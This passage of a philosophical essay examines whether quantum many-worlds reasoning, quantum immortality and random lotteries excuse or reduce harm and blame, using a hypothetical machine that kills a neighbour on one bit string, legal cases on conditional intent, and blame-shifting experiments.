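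O'Brien also objects that Papineau assumes the 50% is an objective probability. On the many-worlds view, every outcome happens, and the dispute is about how each outcome's weight should affect a person's decisions. O'Brien reports that even Wallace, who rejects quantum immortality, doesn't claim to have a conclusive argument against it.

Even if O'Brien is right that people should expect to experience only survival, it doesn't follow that a death in another branch does no harm. That conclusion also requires the premise that nothing is bad unless somebody experiences it, which Papineau rejects. A person can care whether a secret garden will flourish after their death, even if nobody will ever see it. More importantly, if a future is good because it contains a person's experiences, a future without them is worse by comparison. If being alive is worth 10 to Ana and being dead is worth 0, she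 loses 10 by dying, even if she never experiences the loss.

Carroll makes a related point in Literary Hub's excerpt. Even in a single world, almost everyone objects to the prospect of dying instantly and without warning, although they would not be around to mind. They object now, while they are alive and have plans for the future. Carroll thinks that people in a branching world can equally want long and happy lives for all their future selves, and he advises against acting on the quantum suicide argument. His reply requires only that the person deciding cares about what happens next, so it doesn't need a derivation of the Born rule.

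An online comment, *Quantum immortality sounds exactly like the mythical hell*, also starts from the person who decides. It describes a hypothetical pill that makes people ill but convinces them that taking it was a good idea. Their approval is no reason to take the pill. Survivors' approval of a deadly gamble is equally poor evidence, because the gamble kills everyone who would have regretted it.

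O'Brien agrees that indifference to death is no basis for his view, since it would apply just as well in a single world. He thinks the difference in many-worlds is that the person's psychological life continues in another branch, so a death is more like a failure to divide in two. He suggests that whether to care about the branches without a successor is a matter of preference. If so, the owner can't decide it for Ana. O'Brien also limits his principle to the value people get from their own experiences, and he sets aside what they care about for other reasons, especially the grief of those they love.

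The inference is therefore much weaker when the dead are other people. An owner who expects to survive can't infer anything about Ana from that. Even if Ana could also expect to experience only survival, her family would still bury her in branches with a total weight of 1/128. They would be alive and fully conscious in those branches, but a rule that names Ana leaves them out.

David Lewis reached a conclusion similar to Peter Lewis's and found it horrifying. In a 2001 lecture, published in 2004 as *How Many Lives Has Schrödinger's Cat?*, he argued that if quantum states never collapse, people should never expect to die, whatever dangers they meet. Papineau reports that David Lewis saw this as a reason to wish the no-collapse theory false, though that is not a reason to believe it false.

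Lewis worried that dangers injure people as well as kill them. Suppose an accident leaves a person unhurt in 50% of the weight, badly injured in 10% and dead in 40%. The person is then badly injured in one sixth of the weight in which they survive. After many such accidents, they are in terrible condition in nearly all the weight in which they are still alive. Lewis concluded, as Bruce quotes him, that we should mostly expect "cumulative deterioration that stops just short of death". Someone who reasoned this way would have more reason to avoid danger, because injuries would make up a larger share of what they expect to experience.

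Bruce reports that Tegmark and Wallace both answer that consciousness can fade by degrees, so a person may dwindle away without a sharp moment of death. *Why We Shouldn't Pity Schrödinger's Kitty* (2019) instead treats Lewis's problem as a question of which later individuals count as the same person. Both replies make it hard to apply a survivors-only rule, which has to specify exactly who survives. Such a rule counts the harm of putting Ana in a permanent coma only if she is still a survivor; otherwise it implies that her owner did nothing wrong by putting her there.

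### A society that lives with the danger

Much of the debate concerns a single observer whose death would leave others to grieve. O'Brien removes this complication with a story about vacuum decay. In this hypothetical event, a region of space drops to a lower energy state and the change spreads at the speed of light, destroying everything it reaches without warning.

In the story, humanity runs on a new kind of fusion reactor. After twenty years, physicists discover that the reactors should have destroyed the world within minutes, and eventually conclude that they do destroy it, constantly, in branches carrying nearly all the weight. Shutting them down at once would bring famine and war. The people who remain are terrified at first, but life goes on as normal and most of them decide they need not worry. O'Brien takes this as a reason to prefer the expectation of survival, since people could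 maintain that attitude over time.

A survivors-only rule of the third kind permits the reactors and also forbids shutting them down immediately, because the resulting famine and war would harm people in branches that still have survivors, while the reactors harm nobody whom the rule counts. Each hour of operation eliminates almost all the remaining weight of branches with survivors, and the rule gives no reason to save any of it.

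O'Brien's prediction about the survivors' mood may well be correct, but it is poor evidence that the reactors are acceptable. People get used to many dangers, and here anyone who might have reminded the survivors of the danger is dead. He concedes that the calm survivors are a tiny minority of those who faced the danger, and that the dead have no preferences to weigh against theirs.

Papineau considers a theory of physics that would support the reactors' defenders. Some versions of the many-minds interpretation hold that a branch exists only if a conscious mind picks it out. There would then be no branches without survivors, so an act that probably destroyed all sentient life would carry no risk. Papineau finds this far from reassuring. Many-worlds doesn't require a mind to pick out each branch, because decoherence forms branches whether or not anyone is in them.

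### Putting the missing weight back

Multiplying the harm score by the surviving weight doesn't repair the rule, because a plan with few survivors can still look perfect. Ana's killing scores 0, and 0 times 127/128 is still 0.

Multiplying by the surviving weight does work if the score measures safety instead of harm. Let D be the harm of the party's death, which is 10 for Ana, and define safety among survivors as D minus the survivors-only score. The machine that kills Ana on one string has a safety of 10 among survivors, which multiplication reduces to 10 × 127/128, or about 9.92. The machine that injures her has a surviving weight of 1 and a result of about 9.99, so it correctly ranks as safer than the machine that kills her.

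To see why, write W for the surviving weight and H for the sum of weighted harm in the surviving branches. The survivors-only score is H/W, so

W × (D − H/W) = D − [H + (1 − W) × D].

The expression in square brackets is the ordinary weighted sum of harm, with each lost branch counted at D. The multiplication cancels the division, so ranking plans by the result is the same as ranking them by a weight-based rule. With D now set to the harm of everyone's death, the plan that ends all life on 127 strings gets 1/128 of the highest possible safety.

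If the rule is defined by the agent's survival, even this repair is incomplete, because it assigns the same D to every branch in which the agent dies, however many other people die in it. A full repair has to count the actual harm in those branches, which means abandoning the survivors-only rule.

### Survival as evidence about AI risk

Some writers on AI risk reason from assured survival to beliefs about how dangerous AI is. Miller and Turchin, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, begin with a sleeper who will survive the night only by correctly guessing an unknown digit of π or by getting heads on all seven quantum coins. The guess has a 10% chance of being right, and seven heads have a chance of 1 in 128. A survivor who doesn't know which happened should be about 93% confident in the guess:

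0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9/128) ≈ 0.93.

If the sleeper is sure of surviving, it seems they could adopt this confidence before going to bed. But that would let them learn a digit of π by putting themselves in danger, which is absurd. One could instead say that quantum immortality can't improve the guess, because the digit is the same in every branch. The sleeper would then keep their 10% confidence in the guess and expect the coins to save them in the other 90% of cases.

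Miller and Turchin replace the guess with the possibility that AI is less dangerous than many people fear, and the coins with extraordinary luck. Someone convinced of both quantum immortality and a high risk from AI has to decide which explanation of their survival to expect. Miller and Turchin consider giving up on such probabilities, or accepting the 93%. They also consider whether people might already be in a world with conditions that favour their survival, such as a risk of war over Taiwan that could slow AI by cutting the supply of chips. They call this a "future anthropic shadow" and admit they haven't proved it exists.

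These questions are about what to believe, and answering them does not justify creating the danger. If the sleeper's numbers are applied to humanity, the expected surviving weight is 0.1 + 0.9/128, or about 10.7%. Survivors would be right to think there was about a 93% chance that AI had been safe all along. A developer who used that figure to decide whether to go ahead would be accepting an expected loss of more than 89% of the weight.

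In some decisions, it is reasonable to ignore the branches without survivors. Miller and Turchin mention an investor who will benefit from a long-term investment only if humanity survives. If the investment is too small to affect humanity's survival, the investor can decide by considering only the futures with survivors. The surviving weight is the same for every option, so dividing by it doesn't change how the options rank. This reasoning doesn't apply to a developer deciding whether to build a dangerous system, because that decision changes how much weight survives.

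## Whether the random bit takes over intention and blame

Under all the harm rules so far, the verdict on Ana's machine depends on how much harm it does and in which branches. Its owner has another defence, which would work under any of them: the bits killed her. In full, the argument goes like this:

1. The owner chose only to run a lottery.
2. The bits chose the result, and with it Ana's death.
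3. People are responsible only for what they choose.
4. So the owner didn't choose her death and isn't to blame for it.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but all three are open to objection.

### What the owner chose

Anyone who chooses a lottery also chooses its possible outcomes, and so has not chosen only a lottery. Suppose a shop sells two machines that cost the same, pay the same and read seven random bits. If the bits are all zeros, one machine kills Ana and the other plays a tune. An owner who switches on the first machine has chosen that all zeros will lead to Ana's death rather than a tune.

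How bad the choice was depends partly on the owner's intentions. Three people could run machines that kill Ana on the same string, with the same weight of 1/128:

- An enemy of Ana's builds the machine because he wants her dead. He intends the harm.
- A contractor runs it for a client, who pays him whatever string comes up, provided the machine really would kill Ana on seven zeros. He hopes for a different string. He intends the harm on a condition.
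- A manufacturer uses the machine to make something useful, and knows that on seven zeros a part will burst and kill Ana next door. She foresees the harm but doesn't intend it.

If seven zeros come up and Ana survives, the enemy's plan has failed. The contractor may be relieved, but his machine hasn't done what he set it to do. The manufacturer's machine, by contrast, has worked better than she expected. The bits are the same in all three cases, so they can't determine whether someone intended the death.

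The excuse is most useful to the contractor, because he can truthfully say he hoped nobody would die. The US Supreme Court considered a similar excuse in *Holloway v. United States* (1999). Holloway and an armed accomplice followed cars they wanted until the drivers parked, and the accomplice threatened to shoot unless the driver handed over the keys. The accomplice testified that they planned to take the cars without hurting anyone, but that he would have used his gun on a driver who gave him a "hard time". The federal crime of carjacking requires an intent to cause death or serious bodily harm, and Holloway argued that an intention to shoot only if necessary didn't qualify.

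The Court rejected his argument by seven votes to two. It held that a carjacker has the required intent if, at the moment he demands the car, he means to kill or seriously harm the driver if necessary. It doesn't matter whether the driver then hands over the keys. By the same reasoning, the relevant moment in Ana's case is when the contractor switches on the machine. He has the same intention in all 128 branches, because he forms it before they separate.

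The Court reasoned that a carjacker can't cancel an intention to kill by offering to spare a victim who meets a demand the carjacker has no right to make. Ana has no such way out, because nothing she does affects the bits. The Court also cited the Model Penal Code, a model statute from the American Law Institute, under which a conditional purpose counts as a purpose unless the condition removes the harm that the law aims to prevent. For example, someone who takes an umbrella from a stand, meaning to keep it only if it turns out to be their own, doesn't intend to steal. The condition that the bits come up as seven zeros doesn't remove the harm of killing Ana.

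Justice Scalia dissented, arguing that the majority had misread the word "intent". He thought that in ordinary English people can intend something that depends on an event they hope for, such as a trip that depends on their usual bonus, but not something that depends on an event they hope won't happen. A person whose friend is seriously ill would not say, "I intend to go to his funeral next week." In Scalia's usage, the contractor intends to kill Ana if the bits are all zeros, but doesn't simply intend to kill her. Justice Thomas also dissented because he found no settled tradition behind the majority's reading, though he named Delaware, Hawaii and Pennsylvania as states whose codes treat conditional intent as intent.

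This dispute was about the meaning of a word in a statute, and neither dissent treats a conditional plan to kill as innocent. Scalia also worried that juries would have to guess what a robber would have done in circumstances that never arose. Juries wouldn't have to guess what the contractor would have done, because he built his plan into the machine.

If the contractor believes in many-worlds, even his hope is hard to make sense of. He knows that seven zeros will come up in a branch of weight 1/128. He may hope to find himself in a different branch, but he can't hope that no branch will have seven zeros. So his plan to kill Ana if the bits are all zeros is a plan to kill her in that branch.

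### What the bits did

Photons don't choose in the sense that matters for blame, because they have no reasons and can't refuse. If there is only one world, they determine which string appears, but the owner has already decided what each string will do. If the owner rewires the machine so that seven zeros play the tune and seven ones kill Ana, the result that would have killed her will play the tune instead.

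The second premise is even weaker on the many-worlds view. All 128 strings occur, so nothing selects seven zeros over the others. An owner who relies on many-worlds to argue that Ana survives in branches with nearly all the weight can't also argue that the bits selected her death.

Someone might compare the bits to the blank round in a firing squad. By an old custom, one rifle holds a blank and the shooters don't know which. With five rifles, each shooter can believe afterwards that there is a one in five chance they fired it. The blank hides whose bullets hit the prisoner, but not who gave the order or who loaded the rifles, and every shooter still knows that they agreed to fire at a person.

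The bits in Ana's machine leave less unknown than that. Before the reading, nobody can tell whether she will die, but anyone can find out who set up the machine. After the reading, there is no doubt about either.

A closer match would be a device with five buttons, four of which are connected to something that kills a prisoner. Five people press at once, and a quantum draw determines which button does nothing. Each person can then wonder whether their button worked. But on the many-worlds view, this draw removes part of the comfort the blank provides. If an officer loaded the blank the night before, there is a one in five chance that a given shooter fired it in every branch that has formed since. With the quantum draw, each person's button is certain to work in branches that carry four fifths of the total weight.

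### Responsibility without an intention to kill

The third premise would excuse people who take terrible risks, as long as they don't want the worst to happen. *Commonwealth v. Malone*, decided by the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania in 1946, shows why criminal law doesn't accept it. James Malone, aged 17, and William Long, aged 13, were friends who lived in the same house. One evening in February 1945, Malone put a single cartridge in a revolver and suggested a game of "Russian poker". Long told him to go ahead. Malone held the gun to Long's side and pulled the trigger three times. The gun fired on the third pull, and Long died two days later.

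Malone testified that he had put the cartridge in the chamber next to the firing position, hadn't expected the gun to go off, and had meant his friend no harm. The jury accepted that he didn't intend to kill, but still convicted him of second-degree murder. The trial court sentenced him to between five and ten years.

The court upheld the conviction, distinguishing an accidental act from an accidental result. If Malone had carelessly knocked Long off his stool and the fall had killed him, both the act and the death would have been accidents. But Malone pulled the trigger intentionally, even if the death was an accident, and doing so in callous disregard of the likely consequences was enough to show malice. The court put the danger at "at least sixty per cent", which matches pulling the trigger three times on a five-chamber revolver.

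The manufacturer, who only foresees Ana's death, could reply that her machine carries a risk of 0.8%. The court's reasoning applied to acts that a person must expect are likely to kill, and a machine with a 0.8% risk isn't likely to kill. *Malone* therefore doesn't show that she would be guilty of murder, but it does show that a death can depend on chance without being a mere accident. How much risk is too much is the same threshold question that arose for weight-based rules. The court also called Malone's act "uncalled-for", and the manufacturer's reasons matter similarly. Running the machine to make a vaccine would be easier to defend than running it to make toys.

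Low odds don't help the contractor or the enemy as much as they help Malone. Malone hadn't set anything up so that Long would die, but the contractor and the enemy have both set up a machine to kill Ana. A sniper who shoots at someone from so far away that only one shot in 128 would hit has still tried to kill, and the difficulty of the shot doesn't make him merely careless. The contractor's case is less clear because he hopes the machine won't kill, but he has still agreed to have it kill if one of the strings comes up.

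### Delegating to a person or a die

People nevertheless blame others less when chance has determined the result. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, measured this with a game that students in Zurich played for money. In each group of four, one player, called the dictator, chose between two ways of dividing 20 points. The fair split gave everyone 5 points. The unfair split gave 9 each to the dictator and a second player, and 1 each to the other two players, the receivers.

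In one version of the game, the dictator could hand the decision to the second player, who gained as much as the dictator from the unfair split. In another, the dictator could hand it to a computerized die, which everyone knew would choose the unfair split with a probability of 40%. The receivers stated in advance how they would punish the others in each situation. The computer then picked one receiver in each group, who could spend a point to take away up to seven points from other players. On average, they took these amounts from the dictator:

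| What happened | Could delegate to a person | Could delegate to a die |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator chose the unfair split | 4.27 | 4.64 |
| Dictator delegated and the unfair split resulted | 1.31 | 2.98 |
| Dictator delegated and the fair split resulted | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| Dictator chose the fair split | 0.19 | 0.18 |

Handing the unfair decision to another person reduced the dictator's punishment by 69%, compared with 36% for handing it to a die. Receivers took 3.96 points from the person who decided instead. When receivers could punish, 56% of dictators delegated to a person, compared with 17% when they couldn't. In the die version, 39% delegated, but there were only 33 dictators and the difference from 56% was not statistically significant.

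The lower punishment for using the die doesn't prove that the receivers blamed the die for the rest. A dictator who uses it takes a 40% chance of treating the receivers unfairly, which is a smaller wrong than doing so for certain. Averaged over both results, the punishment for using the die was

0.4 × 2.98 + 0.6 × 0.56 ≈ 1.53 points,

or about a third of the 4.64 points for choosing the unfair split directly. The receivers' average punishment was therefore roughly in line with the odds, although they imposed most of it only when the die went against them.

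Bartling and Fischbacher explain the pattern with a simple measure of responsibility. They add up the increases in the probability of the bad result that came from people's moves, leaving out those due to chance, and each person's responsibility is their share of the total. If the bad result doesn't happen, everyone's responsibility is zero. This measure accounted for 42% of the variation in punishment, compared with 29% for a measure of intention and 21% for a measure based on the result alone.

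By this measure, the owner is 100% responsible if Ana dies. Switching on the machine raises Ana's chance of being killed from 0 to 1/128, and the bits then raise it from 1/128 to 1. The second increase is 127 times as large, but it doesn't count because it is due to chance. The owner is therefore the only person who made her death more likely.

The measure compares each move with what an observer expects people to do, which makes it unsuitable as a moral theory, though Bartling and Fischbacher don't claim it is one. When they asked a separate group of students for their expectations, half thought that dictators who decided for themselves would be unfair more than 40% of the time. Given those expectations, using the die made unfairness less likely, so by this measure the dictator had no responsibility. An owner from a town full of murderers could use the same reasoning to escape blame for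 Ana's death.

Argenton, Potters and Yang (2022), in *Receiving Credit*, repeated the game online with American students and found the same pattern of punishment when dictators delegated to a person. In another version, receivers could give rewards, and they rewarded dictators more for choosing the fair split themselves than for leaving it to a delegate who chose it, so delegating gives away credit as well as blame.

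Machines can shift blame more effectively than the die did. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) had participants solve ten visual puzzles, with another player's pay depending on the result. Participants could use their own answers or delegate to a substitute, which was either another participant or an algorithm that performed as well as the participants. After a bad result, delegators fared better if the algorithm had failed than if a person had. By contrast, *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior* (2025) found that people held selfish decision-makers more responsible for following advice from AI than from a human, but didn't punish them differently.

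Ana's bits are more like the die than the algorithm. A person who relies on an algorithm to solve a puzzle is trying to get a good result for somebody, and the algorithm can fail to produce it. No reading of the bits counts as a failure of this kind, because seven zeros are as normal as any other reading.

These experiments also measure what people do, which may not be what is right. Feier and colleagues cite earlier work in which people shifted blame onto a delegate who was effectively powerless. The owner of Ana's machine might get a lighter punishment by blaming the random bits, but that wouldn't make the excuse a good one.

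### The madman with quantum dice

*The Case for Quantum Morality* (Daniel G., 2017), a post on an MIT blog, uses a story to raise the question of what many-worlds changes. A killer locks someone in a room and promises to roll two dice, let him go if both show six, and otherwise kill him. Both show six, but the killer breaks his promise and rolls again. After more than a thousand double sixes in a row, the killer gives up and leaves.

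If the killer rolls quantum dice, then on the many-worlds view the prisoner is dead in branches with 35/36 of the total weight after one roll, and 1,295/1,296 after two. Daniel G. asks what the killer is guilty of in the branch where the prisoner survives. The killer could be guilty of attempted murder or of all the murders in the other branches.

The case for calling this murder is that the deaths in other branches are real and the killer planned them. Suppose a poisoner sends one parcel to each of 36 islands, and 35 of the parcels contain poison. A judge on the island with the harmless parcel would still call him a murderer, even if no ship could ever bring news from the other islands. Branches are more completely cut off from each other than islands are, but losing contact with a victim doesn't normally reduce murder to attempted murder.

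The obvious reply is that someone else committed those murders. In Literary Hub's excerpt, Carroll treats a person's successors in different branches as separate people, like identical twins. The killer who leaves the room shares a past with the killers in the other branches, but he didn't do what they did after the dice landed. He is to blame for everything he did up to the last roll they shared, including planning to kill and locking the door.

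This reply works for someone who kills by hand after seeing the dice, but not for the owner of an automatic machine, who, like the poisoner, acts for the last time before the branches separate. If many-worlds is true, the owner in each of the 127 harmless branches has pressed the switch that killed Ana in the other one. Qureshi-Hurst's doubt about whether people remain the same after branching doesn't help the owner either, since all the successors share the past in which the owner pressed the switch. Her doubt about free will, if sound, would excuse burglars and ordinary murderers just as much.

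A court could hardly convict anyone of a murder in another branch. No witness or body could prove the death, and many-worlds is disputed, so there would always be reasonable doubt. Daniel G. asks whether even the possibility that many-worlds is true should lead to harsher punishment. A legal system that presumes innocence can't punish people for deaths that may never have happened, but it can convict the defendant of attempted murder whichever interpretation of quantum mechanics is correct.

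Moral blame doesn't need that standard of proof. The best argument that many-worlds increases blame starts with what the owner of Ana's machine knows. In a single world, the owner can say that Ana will probably be fine, and usually she will be. An owner who believes in many-worlds knows that she will die in one of the branches and takes the money anyway, and people normally judge a knowing killing more harshly than a risky act. That owner also can't claim that no harm was done, because the harm always happens in some branch. The same defence greatly reduced the dictators' punishment when the die came up fair.

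The argument that blame stays the same compares two owners of identical machines, one who believes in a single world and one who believes in many-worlds. Both expose Ana to the same odds for the same money, and both would stop if the odds seemed too high. It would be strange if the first owner could become less blameworthy just by coming to believe in many-worlds. The certainty of harm in some branch doesn't distinguish the owner from ordinary drivers, since under many-worlds every driver is also certain to harm someone in some branch.

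The second argument is more convincing about the amount of blame, but the first is right about how blame should vary with the result. In a single world, people disagree about whether a lucky gambler deserves less blame than an unlucky one. On the many-worlds view, the lucky and unlucky owners both exist, and the same press of the switch produced both, so it is hard to see why one should be more to blame for it than the other. They can still owe other people different things, because Ana's family has lost her only in the branch where she died, and only the owner there can compensate them.

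Daniel G. also asks whether punishment should be proportional to the number of worlds in which the killer succeeds. Counting worlds has the same problems that ruled out branch-counting rules, but punishment could be proportional to the worlds' total weight instead. If murder carries 20 years in prison, the owner of Ana's machine would get 1/128 of that, about 57 days, in every branch. Giving the full 20 years only in the branch where she dies would give the same weighted average. So a believer in many-worlds can object that punishing by results treats equally guilty people differently, but not that it is too lenient on average.

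Punishment by weight makes sense for carelessness. It also fits Daniel G.'s reversed story, in which the madman kills only if a thousand rolls all come up double six. A plan that depends on that outcome is hardly a plan, since the outcome's weight is below 10<sup>−1556</sup>. Daniel G. points out that people who drive to work run a greater risk of killing someone.

Scaling punishment to the weight of the fatal outcome works badly for people who seriously intend to kill. The hired killer with the twenty-bit machine would serve about ten minutes for each run, which someone who badly wanted the victim dead would willingly accept. Attempted murder is a serious crime partly because of what the attacker is trying to do, even if the attacker is a poor shot. Weight should matter to punishment mainly when it affects how reckless an act was, or when it is so small that nobody could take the plan seriously.

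### Fair lotteries

There are also good reasons to let chance decide who is harmed when someone must be. In his 1977 article "Should the Numbers Count?", the philosopher John Taurek described a case in which one person needs all of a drug to survive, while five others need only a fifth of it each. He said he would toss a coin, to give each of the six an equal chance. But the coin saves three lives on average, while giving the drug to the five saves five, so many people would toss a coin only when the numbers are equal.

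Suppose Ana and another patient, Ben, both need the same single dose. On average, tossing a coin for the dose does no more good than giving it to Ana. The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that a coin toss can still be better, because it gives the second person a fair chance. Like Price's objection to adding up branches, his argument makes the value of a plan depend on more than the average value of its results. To explain why a coin toss can be better, the philosopher John Broome argued in his 1990 article "Fairness" that fairness requires satisfying equal claims equally. Ana and Ben have equal claims to the drug, but only one can receive it, so giving each an equal chance is the nearest substitute for equal satisfaction.

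A quantum bit appears to do better than a substitute. On the many-worlds view, each method distributes the drug differently:

| Method | Weight in which Ana lives | Weight in which Ben lives |
|---|---|---|
| Give the dose to Ana | 100% | 0% |
| Draw from a stored seed | 100% or 0%, with equal probability | 0% or 100%, the opposite of Ana's |
| Draw with a quantum bit | 50% | 50% |

By using the quantum bit, the doctor has in a sense divided an indivisible dose. Before the draw, Ana and Ben can each be sure that some of their successors will survive. Someone who thinks fairness requires a real share of the good, not just a chance of it, has a reason to prefer this method.

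After the draw, the gain is harder to find. If Ben loses, he receives nothing from the Ben who won, just as Carroll's physicist gained nothing from a counterpart's million dollars. He might take some comfort that a version of himself survived, but he has the same objection to dying as he would after an ordinary draw. The same answer also applies, that he and Ana had equal chances and there was only one dose.

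The quantum draw also creates the kind of inequality Carroll discussed, since Ana lives in one branch and dies in another. Unlike in his example, there is also inequality within each branch, because one patient lives and the other dies whatever the doctor does. Someone who cared only about equality between branches would have to give Ana the dose and let Ben die in every branch. That would be very unfair to Ben, which supports Carroll's doubt that differences between branches matter much. Matters may be more complicated when one patient has a stronger claim than the other, the case Papineau and Rowe single out.

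In practice, the best reason to use a quantum bit is that nobody can predict it, so the doctor can't arrange for a friend to win. An ordinary draw that nobody can rig is just as fair if there is only one world, and perhaps also if there are many.

The doctor doesn't need to claim that the bit chose who would die. She chose to hold the draw, she would have saved both patients if she could, and she can explain to Ben why she didn't just give the dose to Ana. The owner of Ana's machine has no such explanation, because nobody had to die. Even if each of the 128 strings carried a different neighbour's name, so that all of them had an equal chance of being killed, the owner would have no reason to kill one of them.
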